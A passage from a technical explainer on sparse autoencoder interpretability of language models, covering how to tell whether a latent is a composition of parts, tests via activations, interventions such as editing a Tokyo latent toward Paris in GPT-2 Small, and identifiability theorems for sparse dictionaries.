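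A component shared by all the months hardly affects the result. If half of each month's squared length comes from a shared "month" direction and the other half from its place on the circle, January and March still explain 99.5% of February.

Nava and Wyart describe earlier theoretical work on when to expect such curves. If discrete attributes such as gender determine which words occur together, the word vectors form parallelograms, the structure behind "king − man + woman = queen". Continuous attributes, such as the season of a month or the latitude and longitude of a city, give smooth shapes such as circles and maps. A latent for Lyon might therefore lie between latents for Paris and Marseille without being composed of them. Months, dates, places and quantities are obvious sets to check for this effect.

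The test for alternation gives the wrong answer on a circle. A February activation has positive fitted strengths for both January and March, so the two seem to be present together, but their strengths can't vary independently. If "blue" and "square" are separate features, activations occur at blue alone, at square alone and at their full sum, which is 1.41 times as long as either. On the circle, the full sum of January and March would be 1.73 times as long as either, but the February activations between them are the same length as the others.

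Another sign is that the parts are interchangeable. If orthogonal matching pursuit starts with January, it chooses April next rather than March, because April is orthogonal to January and covers the whole residual. It returns $0.87\,d_{\text{Jan}}+0.50\,d_{\text{Apr}}$. February is also exactly December plus April, so removing both January and March from the candidates leaves the explained share at 100%. If "blue" and "square" are the only parts available for "blue square", removing either one lowers the share to 50%.

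The number of dimensions the latents span also helps distinguish a curve from a composition. Twelve months on a circle span two dimensions, or three with a shared component, while twelve combinations of three colours and four forms span six. So if many latents decompose into one another and together span only two or three dimensions, they are more likely to lie on a curve than to combine independent parts.

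### Telling the causes apart

Plotting the activations in the plane of two candidate parts, $p$ and $q$, shows much of the difference. The third column of the table lists where the relevant inputs fall when all strengths are about equal. For absorption and hierarchy, $p$ is the parent and $q$ is what remains of the child.

| Cause | Geometry of the decoder direction | Activations that occur | Separating test |
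|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of independent features | Sum of the parts, with little left over | $p$, $q$ and $p+q$ | Each part recurs in other latents and also occurs without the other |
| Absorption | Parent plus the child's own direction | $p$ and $p+q$, never $q$ | The remainder recurs in no other latent, and the parent's share falls with a higher L0 or nested dictionaries |
| Hierarchy in the model | Parent plus an orthogonal difference | $p$ and $p+q$, never $q$ | The parent component is present in activations without any SAE, and the difference occurs under no other parent |
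| Several senses in one latent | Between the senses | $p$ or $q$, never $p+q$ | Strengths fitted together alternate from input to input |
| Curved feature set | Exact or nearly exact sum of neighbours | An arc from $p$ to $q$ at constant length | Other pairs fit equally well, and the whole family spans two or three dimensions |

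## Testing a decomposition against activations and model behaviour

Researchers train an SAE on activations from a finished language model, which never uses the SAE's decoder. The SAE could therefore learn a "blue square" direction that is close to the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction even if the model never uses the two separately. Three tests, given here in order of increasing effort, check whether it does. The first measures the parts in activations on ordinary text. The second runs the model on unfamiliar combinations, and the third edits the parts and measures how the model's predictions change.

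### Measuring the parts in raw activations

The activation test starts with inputs on which the latent is active. After subtracting the mean activation, fit the strengths of all candidate parts to each activation together, by least squares. For two parts $p$ and $q$ with a cosine of $g$, the strengths are

$$u=\frac{\langle x,p\rangle-g\,\langle x,q\rangle}{1-g^2},\qquad v=\frac{\langle x,q\rangle-g\,\langle x,p\rangle}{1-g^2}.$$

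Finding "blue" in these activations is only weak evidence that it is a meaningful part of the latent. If the latent has activation $a$ and the SAE reconstructs the input well, the activation vector contains $a\,d$, where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction. Since $d$ overlaps with $p$, the direction for "blue", so does the activation vector. Even a meaningless part returned by matching pursuit would pass this check. A more informative test is whether the strengths of the parts vary independently and whether each part also occurs without the others.

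Under a local code, a single quantity sets the strength of the whole "blue square" direction, so the blue strength $u$ and the square strength $v$ rise and fall together in a fixed ratio. Under a compositional code they can vary separately, so a pale blue square can have weak blue and strong square. Other active features make this difference harder to see. For example, 40 features active at strength 1, in unrelated directions in 768 dimensions, add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40/768}$, or 0.23, to each measured strength. If blue and square vary independently and uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, $(u-v)/\sqrt2$ then has a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with 0.23 under a local code that weights both parts equally. A few hundred inputs are enough to detect that difference. In a real model, the noise level should be measured with random directions that match the activations'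 covariance.

Some features may be simply present or absent, with no variation in strength to measure. The average activations $\bar x$ on four kinds of input can still distinguish the codes:

$$I=\bar x_{\text{blue square}}-\bar x_{\text{blue circle}}-\bar x_{\text{red square}}+\bar x_{\text{red circle}} .$$

Under a compositional code, $I$ is zero, because each colour and each form is added once and subtracted once. Under a local code with four orthogonal directions of length one, $I$ has length 2. The difference between blue square and blue circle has length $\sqrt2$ under both codes, so the ratio of the length of $I$ to the length of this difference is 0 for a compositional code and 1.41 for a local one. A model that adds the parts and also has a dedicated direction of half their length for each combination would have a ratio of 0.63.

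This comparison needs no SAE, and it avoids a mistake we could make by checking only whether the parts occur separately. Under a local code, the average of the directions for blue circles, blue triangles and blue squares overlaps with the activation on every blue input. That average would therefore look like a "blue" part that also occurs without "square", even though the model has no such feature.

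The four combinations should appear in the same set of sentences, so that the other features mostly cancel. If the sentences were unrelated, 40 other features of strength 1 would leave noise of length 0.13 in $I$ even after averaging 10,000 inputs per combination.

"Einstein" is harder to test because sentences about him often mention physics, so "science" may come from the surrounding words. Replacing his name with an unknown one in the same sentence shows how much of the strength of "science" comes from the name.

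The activation test is more important for meta-latents than for latents from a smaller SAE. A meta-SAE trains only on decoder directions, so the model may never produce one part of a decomposition without the others. The test also detects latents with alternating senses, because their parts never occur together.

### Inactive latents are not missing features

Checking whether the SAE's own latents for the parts are active would be quicker, but a latent can switch off for reasons that have little to do with the property it represents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) measures how often this happens, but it studies sets of whole latents and doesn't decompose any single latent into parts.

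Researchers took 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives before each noun. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the noun switched off once adjectives came before it. If latents combined by simple addition, "yellow shovel" would keep all the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". The loss grew with the number of adjectives, though more slowly after the second. The pattern was broadly the same in all the models they tested, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

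Bolik and colleagues then applied the same SAE to the model's earlier layers. In the middle layers of Google's Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the computation. About 80% of these had an input close to zero on the noun at the layer where they switched off, and few had strongly negative inputs. So the match with the latent's encoder had usually faded, with no sign of a strong opposing component.

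Absorption could explain such losses, if a "yellow shovel" latent replaced the general one. Bolik and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, because SAEs with nested dictionaries, which reduce absorption, showed much the same trends as the others. However, their nested SAEs were all trained on Gemma 3 models and the others on GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, so the difference in language models confounds the comparison. Grammar is another possible cause. A latent for "noun directly after *a*" should switch off when an adjective intervenes, and this wouldn't mean that the model has lost information about shovels. Comparing "yellow shovel" with "wet shovel" would show which losses are specific to the colour.

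Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data made by summing known, nearly orthogonal features. The latents active on a pair of features largely matched the combined set active on each feature alone, with an overlap typically between 0.8 and 1. The exceptions came mostly from narrow dictionaries. SAEs can therefore preserve sets of latents when the data are simple sums, but real activations differ from this ideal in ways the study doesn't fully identify. The activation test should thus fit the part directions to the raw activation rather than rely on which latents are active.

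### New combinations

An SAE can memorise common pairings, so rare ones are a harder test of a decomposition. Suppose the SAE's training data contain blue things and hexagons but no blue hexagons. If the model uses a compositional code, the "blue" and "hexagon" directions should reproduce the relevant part of its activation on a blue hexagon. If the model instead has a dedicated direction for blue hexagons, those two directions should leave much of that part unexplained.

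This prediction assumes that the pairing is missing from the SAE's training data but present in the language model's. Such pairings should exist, because SAE training sets are usually much smaller. If the pairing is missing from both, the model can't have learned a dedicated direction for it. A good fit then shows that the model can add the two parts, but the model may still have dedicated directions for common pairings such as "blue square".

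Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, ran a version of this test on artificial activations, where the correct answer is known. They generated each activation by adding a few features with strengths between 0 and 1 and compressing the result into fewer dimensions than there were features. One target feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test data. The task was to tell whether the target's strength exceeded 0.5.

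Linear probes did worse on the new combinations. A probe can score well in training by relying on features that usually accompany the target, but these are absent in the test. Compression makes this worse, because a boundary that is a simple threshold on the target feature's strength can become curved in activation space. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw activations.

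The problem was solvable, however. FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a sparse sum separately for each input, reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations when given the true feature directions, for every number of features from 50 to 10,000. A similar algorithm that also had to learn the directions reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With more features, it fell behind the probe because the directions it learned were poor.

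A failed linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a part is missing. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million possible features, 100 of them active at once. In theory, about 920 dimensions are enough to recover the features with a sparse search, but a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical language model has a few thousand dimensions. If a probe for "blue" fails on blue hexagons, it makes sense to try a sparse fit before concluding that "blue" isn't there.

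### Encoder failures and dictionary failures

An SAE can fail on a new combination because its encoder activates the wrong latents or because its decoder directions are wrong. To tell these causes apart, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative search that should find the correct latent strengths if the directions are right. FISTA brought no meaningful improvement, even when it started from the encoder's own output. The encoder had problems too, but the dictionary's wrong directions were the limiting factor.

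More data didn't close the gap either. With 100 features, ten of them active, and 47 dimensions, the method that learned its dictionary by sparse search recovered the features almost perfectly after about 1,000 examples, with its average correlation to the true features rising from 0.5 to 0.98. The SAEs did worse than the linear probe at every amount of data. At 5,000 features, even sparse search learned directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones.

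The same separation is possible in a language model, though without the true directions as a reference. If the encoder reconstructs "blue hexagon" poorly but a sparse fit with the same dictionary reconstructs it well, the problem is in the encoder. If both fail, researchers can check whether the dictionary also reconstructs "blue" and "hexagon" poorly on ordinary inputs that contain only one of them. If it does, the part directions are probably wrong. If it reconstructs each one well alone but not the two together, the model probably doesn't represent the pairing as a simple sum. Testing only the encoder could lead a researcher to mistake an SAE failure for a local code.

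Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on real activations, but only on familiar kinds of text. On eight classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse search with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8%, a probe on raw activations 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. They note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. So it is still unknown whether SAEs on language models fail on new combinations for the same reason.

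*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) trains a decoder on concepts researchers chose in advance, instead of discovering them during training. It reports generalisation to new combinations of concepts for prompt embeddings in Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. This result fits the view that finding the directions is the hard part, but it doesn't show that a decomposition found without labels has the same parts.

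### Turning Tokyo into a French-speaking city

A part that passes both tests may still have no effect on the model's predictions. The intervention test checks for an effect by changing one part of an activation and then running the rest of the model. Replacing "blue" with "red" should change the model's answers about colour but not about form if the code is compositional. In a local code, later layers respond to the combination as a whole, so removing one part should weaken all the combination's properties together.

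Bussmann, Pearce and Leask tried this with cities in GPT-2 Small, using a simplified version of the RAVEL benchmark. They tested the country, language, continent and currency of Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, which they chose because the names and the relevant attributes are all single tokens. GPT-2 Small is poor at writing out such facts, so they compared the log-probabilities of the possible answers.

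The SAE with 49,152 latents has one latent for Tokyo and another for Paris. The researchers first swapped the whole latents by setting the Tokyo latent to zero at every token and the Paris latent to the value it has on text about Paris. All four answers changed to those for Paris.

For a finer edit, they used the two latents' meta-latents. Tokyo has four: city references, names starting with T, references to Japan, and an ending written as "-i\*o". Paris shares the one for city references and has four of its own: French cities and regions, features of Romance languages such as accents, capital cities, and "-us" substrings. The edit works as follows:

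1. Set some of Tokyo's meta-latents to zero.
2. Add some of Paris's, at the strength they have in the Paris latent.
3. Rebuild the latent's direction from the result and rescale it to the usual length.
4. Use this direction in place of the original Tokyo direction.

In the main example, the researchers removed the parts for city references, names starting with T and Japan, and added the one for Romance languages. The model then preferred French and the euro, but still placed Tokyo in Japan and in Asia. The table gives the log-probability of the Paris answer minus that of the Tokyo answer, so a positive number means that the model prefers the Paris answer:

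| Attribute | Before | Whole latents swapped | Meta-latents swapped | Shift relative to whole swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | −5.8 | +9.3 | −1.0 | 32% |
| Language | −6.8 | +4.3 | +1.3 | 74% |
| Continent | −2.4 | +1.3 | −1.2 | 32% |
| Currency | −3.8 | +0.9 | +1.8 | 119% |

The edit had some effect on geography. "Japan" was about 330 times as likely as "France" before the edit and less than three times as likely afterwards. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask acknowledge that some of the results are marginal.

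The shifts are still more selective than a partial change from Tokyo to Paris would be. If the edit had moved every attribute the same fraction of the way, country would have changed first, at 38% of the full shift, and currency last, at 81%. Instead, currency changed and country did not. This is the best evidence in the study that the parts affect different attributes.

### Limits of the city experiment

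This informal case study covers three cities and reports detailed results for only one pair. Even before any edit, the correct answer "Japan" had a probability of only about 1 in 70,000. The experiment therefore compares a few very unlikely words and doesn't show that the model would write that people in Tokyo speak French. The researchers didn't measure whether the edits damaged the model's other abilities.

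The edits came from a search over every combination of the two cities' meta-latents. If the search could remove any subset of Tokyo's four meta-latents and add any subset of the four that only Paris has, it covered 256 edits. The post lists successful edits for four of the 15 possible sets of attributes. It reports no results on prompts outside the search, so some of the selectivity may be luck. One easy check would be to apply the chosen edits to reworded questions. Another would be to repeat the search with random directions in place of the meta-latents and count how often it finds equally selective edits.

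Some successful edits make sense. For example, the meta-latent for French cities and regions makes the model place Tokyo in Europe. But the meta-latent for "-us" substrings makes it place Tokyo in France, and nobody has explained why. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask mention that few capitals end in "-us", but they find this explanation unsatisfactory, and "Paris" doesn't have that ending. The description may miss what the meta-latent does.

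The rescaling step could also contribute. The edit with "-us" removes three of Tokyo's four parts, so the rebuilt direction consists largely of the "-i\*o" and "-us" parts, and rescaling it to the usual length strengthens both. Perhaps almost any part of Paris would then have a large effect. Adding an unrelated meta-latent after the same removals would test this.

Adding the Romance-language part to Tokyo also doesn't show whether the model uses that part to represent Paris. The part might make "French" and "euro" more likely in any sentence. Removing it from Paris would test this more directly. If the model does use the part there, "French" should become less likely while "France" stays about the same.

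### When effects don't add

An intervention on several parts is easy to interpret only if their effects are additive. The decoder adds directions, but the layers after it are nonlinear, so two edits can reinforce or cancel each other. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures how far effects depart from additivity. Like the study of adjectives, it combines whole latents, not the parts of one latent.

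For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, kept a random subset $S$ and removed the contributions of the rest:

$$x(S)=x-\sum_{i\notin S}f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

They did this for 384 subsets per prompt and recorded how the model's behaviour changed, for example its preference for the correct verb form. On 256 of the subsets, they fitted a prediction that gives each latent a fixed effect and adds these up:

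$$g(S)\approx\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i .$$

The other 128 subsets served to test it. The main score is the share of variation in behaviour that the prediction leaves unexplained.

Ma, Mei and Sala tested six behaviours in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Simple addition often worked well, leaving a median of only 2.2% unexplained for verb agreement in Mistral. Adding a term for each pair of latents still improved the ranking of subsets in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

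Additive effects alone don't show that the parts are the right ones. If the rest of the model were exactly linear over the tested range, the effects of any parts would add perfectly, even those of the arbitrary split of $d$ into $\tfrac12(d+u)$ and $\tfrac12(d-u)$. Ma and colleagues therefore included a control that mixes the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors, which span the same space and have the same sum but don't correspond to individual latents. In all 18 settings, the original latents left less unexplained than the mixtures. For verb agreement in Mistral, the mixtures left 12% unexplained, more than five times as much as the original latents.

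The same control could test a meta-SAE's decomposition of a single latent. For the Einstein latent, one would remove subsets of its six parts, then do the same with random mixtures of those parts. If removing the real parts had more nearly additive effects, that would be evidence that the model's later layers process them separately. The control is useless with only two parts, because the only mixture that meets the conditions swaps the two.

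Effects added up much less well when the researchers combined directions for steering. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B, measuring the response on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Adding the individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained. Including pairs reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

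The Tokyo edit also adds directions that weren't already present, so its combined effects may be equally hard to predict. If one part changes the language and another changes the continent, adding both may not change exactly those two attributes. This wouldn't prove that the city has a local code, because the parts could interact in later layers. Testing each part alone, each pair, and the full set would show whether the parts interact.

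### Order in the strengths

Even a correct list of parts can leave out something the model uses, such as their order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so an unweighted sum of those parts is the same for both. A model can encode the order by giving the parts different weights. *Order by Scale* found that a small attention-only transformer represents the order of two items by their relative magnitudes.

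*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on a toy model of this kind, whose task is to copy pairs of items in the right order. The model has no separate feature for order. In one SAE, one latent's activation correlated at 0.81 with how much more the model attends to the first item than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling the highly correlated latent swapped the two items in 50% of all outputs, and in 78% of the outputs on which it was active. The intervention shows that the model depends on the size of the latent's contribution, which cannot be seen from a record of which latents are on.

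The same problem affects lists of parts. Suppose the model represents "A then B" as $3A+2B$ and "B then A" as $2A+3B$, where $A$ and $B$ are orthogonal unit vectors. If an SAE has a latent for each order, both decompose into the same two parts and differ only in the weights. Their directions have a cosine of $12/13 \approx 0.92$, so a filter for near-duplicates with a cut-off of 0.9 would treat them as copies of one latent. A decomposition should therefore report the weight of each part, and the intervention test should vary the strength of each part as well as remove parts entirely.

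Researchers can also use small models to check a decomposition against a known mechanism. In *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a two-layer transformer learns to retrieve facts of the form "Alice lives in Paris". Its first layer marks each fact with an address that is approximately the sum of a direction for the entity and one for the relation, and stores the answer separately. The second layer finds the matching address and retrieves the answer. Because this circuit is known, researchers can test whether a method decomposes the address correctly. It should recover "Alice" and "lives in", but not "Paris".

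## Whether the data can determine the true parts

Tests on activations can find the true parts only if the activations contain a trace of them. The toy model of Anders, Neo and colleagues, in which SAEs learned combinations, shows how this condition can fail. It has two pairs of features, $x_1, x_2$ and $y_1, y_2$, and most inputs contain one feature from each pair, as a coloured shape has one colour and one form. The model compresses the four feature strengths into two hidden numbers and is trained to recover all four from them. After training, $x_1$ and $x_2$ point in opposite directions along one axis of the hidden plane, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ do the same along the perpendicular axis. The researchers then trained SAEs on the hidden numbers under three data conditions.

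In the first condition, the two features in an input always had the same strength. The best SAE learned the combinations, such as $x_2+y_1$, and only one of five training runs found any of the original features. In the second condition, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. The SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly, at nearly every learning rate and sparsity penalty, although the researchers had expected the variation to help them find the original features. A few runs did find original features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with combinations.

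In the third condition, some inputs contained only one feature. The SAEs found the original features more often, but not reliably, even when 75% of the inputs had a single feature. The researchers also tried penalising the cosine similarity between decoder directions, as Till had suggested. This didn't help, and couldn't have in this model, because the four diagonals are at the same angles to each other as the four original directions.

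### Diagonals and axes

Commenters objected that the SAEs' results were not errors. One pointed out that a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and that the SAE receives only the hidden numbers, which contain no information about which axes the experimenters intended. Another argued that the diagonals were the data's principal directions, so an SAE should learn them. The lead author largely agreed, and conceded that the true features of the first dataset were not the ones he had intended.

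The objection is correct for the first dataset. All of its points lie on the two diagonals, so four diagonal features that occur one at a time would produce exactly the same data. No method could determine from the data which explanation is true, and the diagonal one is simpler.

In the second dataset, the points fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes. The two original coordinates are independent, but the diagonal coordinates are not, because a point at a corner of the square can have only one value along the other diagonal. Independent component analysis, a standard method for finding statistically independent coordinates, would recover the original features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, could not distinguish the diagonals from other directions in either dataset, because the variance is the same in every direction.

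What favours the diagonals is the L1 penalty. The table gives the average sum of activations that an SAE with four latents needs for an exact reconstruction, assuming that single features have the same range of strengths as paired ones:

| Strengths | Inputs with one feature | Latents on the original axes | Latents on the diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0% | 1.000 | 0.707 |
| Independent | 0% | 1.000 | 0.943 |
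| Independent | 50% | 0.750 | 0.825 |
| Independent | 75% | 0.625 | 0.766 |

When the features' strengths are independent, the original features give a lower training loss once about 22% of the inputs contain only one feature. So the failures in the third condition probably come from training getting stuck in a bad solution. Till noted in the comments that many of the SAEs hadn't found the best solution to their training objective, perhaps because such a small model has few ways to escape a bad one.

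The second dataset also shows that the answer can depend on what we assume about features. The axes and the diagonals both reconstruct the data exactly. We get the axes if we assume the features are independent, and the diagonals if we assume they give the smallest sum of activations.

### Properties that never separate

When two properties always occur together in a fixed ratio, no assumption about sparsity or independence can identify their separate directions. Suppose that everything blue is square and everything square is blue, always at equal strength $a$, and that the directions for blue and square are $b$ and $s$. The activations then contain only $a(b+s)$, which any other pair of directions with the same sum would fit equally well. Identifying $b$ and $s$ from the data requires inputs with only one of the properties, or at least inputs in which their strengths vary separately. Interventions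 might still show that later layers respond to only part of the combined direction, but that is evidence about the model's weights, not its activations.

A one-sided version of the problem occurs whenever one feature implies another, as "corgi" implies "dog". Let $p$ and $q$ be the directions for dog and corgi, with strengths $u$ and $v$. For any $\lambda\ge0$,

$$u\,p+v\,q=(u+\lambda v)\,p+v\,(q-\lambda p).$$

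The right-hand side also has two non-negative strengths, and each is positive on exactly the same inputs as before. The data can therefore determine when "corgi" is present without determining how much of the "dog" direction belongs to it. A negative $\lambda$ gives partial absorption, as long as $u+\lambda v$ stays positive. So even unlimited activation data may not determine how much of a child feature's direction comes from its parent.

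### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, set out conditions under which the true parts are determined. They start from a postulate: every representation a model produces is a sum

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i ,$$

where the $a_i$ are $M$ atomic directions of length one, the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are nonzero on any input. The directions must also be well separated, in the sense that there is a constant $\gamma>0$ with

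$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i a_i\Big\|\ge\gamma\,\|v\|$$

for every list of weights $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This guarantees that two different sums of $K$ atoms never give the same vector, because their difference has at most $2K$ terms and cannot be zero.

The coherence condition of Donoho and Elad guarantees that the strengths can be recovered when the dictionary is known. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a related condition based on the spark, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2K$, each sum of $K$ directions is unique. The toy model fails this condition because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are opposite, which makes the spark 2.

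For the data to determine the dictionary itself, Peng and colleagues require that for every choice of $K$ atoms, some inputs use exactly those atoms, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. For $K=2$, this means that the pairs of strengths can't all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin. The first toy dataset fails this condition too, because its strengths are equal and so every pair lies on the same line.

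Under these conditions, they prove the following about any other well-separated dictionary that reproduces every representation exactly:

- It can't use fewer than $K$ directions per input.
- If it has the same size and also uses at most $K$ directions, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than $M$ directions, it needs at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.

The first two results have a short proof. Take any $K$ atoms. The rival dictionary reproduces each sum of these atoms with at most $k$ of its own directions, and there are only finitely many sets of $k$ directions. By richness, the span of one of those sets must contain all $K$ atoms, which requires $k\ge K$. If $k=K$, the two spans are identical. Take two groups of $K$ atoms that share exactly one atom. Their spans meet only in the line along that atom. The matching spans of the rival dictionary meet in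 the same line, so it must also be one of the rival's directions. The third result is harder. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and provide a machine-checked formalisation.

They illustrate the idea with a person who has to describe the world in very few words and sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. Replacing "sidewalk" and "tree" with "sidewalktree" would shrink the vocabulary and shorten the daily description. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would also need the word "nosidewalk" and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary would then still have two words, and descriptions of lone trees would be longer. This argument depends on some trees standing alone, since "sidewalktree" would be the better word if none did.

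### Coloured shapes under the theorem

The nine coloured shapes show that the atomic dictionary depends on the data. Suppose each input contains one shape, and its colour and form always have equal strength. The six part directions can describe every input using two at a time, but they fail the richness condition because "red" and "blue" never occur together and the strengths never vary separately. The nine combination directions need only one per input and satisfy all the conditions with $K=1$, so by the theorem they are the atomic dictionary. The six parts form a smaller dictionary, which the theorem allows because they need twice as many directions per input.

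If "atomic" means not decomposable into directions that the model also uses separately, then "blue square" is not atomic, because its "blue" is the same direction as the "blue" in blue circles. The theorem depends only on the size of the dictionary and the number of directions per input, so it doesn't account for this sharing between combinations. When blue and square vary independently in strength, a single direction no longer reproduces every blue square exactly, and the nine combinations lose their advantage.

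The separation condition rules out any dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square" together, because $b+s-\sqrt2\,d=0$ makes the three directions linearly dependent. SAE training does not prevent such dictionaries, and Till's example of an SAE with all three latents is one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries for which the strengths are unique.

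Richness is also a demanding condition. With 131,072 atoms and 128 active at a time, there are more than $10^{400}$ combinations, and every one would have to occur in some possible text. Many can't occur because they contain properties that exclude each other. A weaker condition may be enough in practice, but the proof uses the full one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that such a theorem applies to a model's activations only if its assumptions hold there, or if a further result covers cases where they don't.

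### What an undersized dictionary recovers

Real SAEs have fewer latents than a model has features, and they only approximate its activations. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms sorted from most to least common. A dictionary of size $m$ whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers atom $i$ if

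$$p_i\ \ge\ C\sum_{j>m}p_j .$$

The sum is the combined prevalence of the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. As $m$ grows, the sum shrinks and more atoms pass the threshold, starting with the most common. Each recovered atom has a latent with nearly the same direction and activity pattern.

The theorem requires the dictionary to use the true number of atoms per input, $K$, and the strengths of the active atoms to vary over their whole range. For any two atoms, each must also occur without the other at least a fraction $\rho$ of the time. In the proof, $C$ grows at least in proportion to $1/\rho$. So if "blue" occurs without "square" only 1% of the time, the proof requires a far more common feature, or a far larger dictionary, than if "blue" occurs without "square" half the time.

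The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. If prevalence falls as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, the number of recovered atoms grows at least as fast as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=2$ and $m=4{,}096$ latents, the bound is 64 atoms times an unknown constant. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, which is roughly the value for word frequencies in text, the guarantee disappears. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight, and SAEs trained on their simulated data recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

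The dependence on $K$ is more troubling, because nobody knows its value for a real model. The simulations suggest that the method tolerates some error in $K$, but with too few active latents, training would again favor learning combinations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related failure in which features shrink or vanish from the SAE when the true features aren't sparse enough.

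A third theorem extends the result to hierarchies, where a parent is active whenever one of its children is. It guarantees only the pattern of activity, not the direction, for the reason given by the identity for "dog" and "corgi".

### Latents that persist as dictionaries grow

If the theory is right, many latents of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The models were Google's gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, and raised $k$ from 32 for the smallest to 128 for the largest. They called a latent persistent if it had a one-to-one match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE.

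About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs were persistent. The share was lower at the other two sizes for which they give full controls:

| SAE size | $k$ | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched after retraining with a new seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

At 32,768 latents, nearly half of the dictionary changes when only the seed changes (last column), so the larger SAEs lose few latents beyond those lost to retraining alone. At 512 latents, retraining changes little, and most of the loss comes from the change in size and sparsity. This fits the theory, since the smallest dictionary leaves out the most and so benefits most from merging atoms.

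When Peng and colleagues retrained these three SAEs with $k=128$, persistence fell to between 39% and 64%, except in the largest Nemotron SAE, where it rose slightly. In the larger dictionaries, common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts.

A second test compared SAEs trained on different texts. Pairs of 16,384-latent SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, whereas at most 15% of principal components were shared. Some of these pairs had training texts in common, because one of the five collections contained the other four. Principal components are also a weak baseline, because they must be at right angles to each other and a small change in the data can rotate them freely when several have similar variances. Still, even 26% is far more than chance would give at a cosine of 0.7 in thousands of dimensions.

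### Parents that vanish and return

The third test used hierarchies with known answers: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of organisms. For each category, the researchers chose the single latent that best detected it and measured its accuracy on new examples. Accuracy was highest in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, for both broad and narrow categories. If larger dictionaries only split features more finely, accuracy on the broad categories should have fallen.

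Some parents disappeared at intermediate sizes. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" was active on words with three different beginnings, in the Gemini SAEs:

| SAE size | $k$ | Words in "ab-" | Words in "ap-" | Words in "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with what they call molecules, latents whose directions are sums of atoms. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one latent learns "pet" plus a little "dog" and "cat", and this latent is active on every pet. An SAE with two latents learns "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", and neither is active on all pets. An SAE with three can learn each atom separately. In the 2,048-latent SAE, the direction of the "ab-" latent is indeed roughly $0.85$ times the largest SAE's "ab-" direction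 plus $0.36$ times its "a" direction.

These decompositions treat the latents of the largest SAE as the atoms, so they can't show that those latents are atomic. Also, not every "molecule" is a conjunction. One molecule from the 4,096-latent SAE is active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, so it mixes senses that occur in different texts.

Whether the parent returns seems to depend more on sparsity than on size. When the researchers set $k=128$ for the small SAEs as well, the dip disappeared. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about low L0, and means that the table doesn't isolate the effect of adding latents.

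### Can both sides be right?

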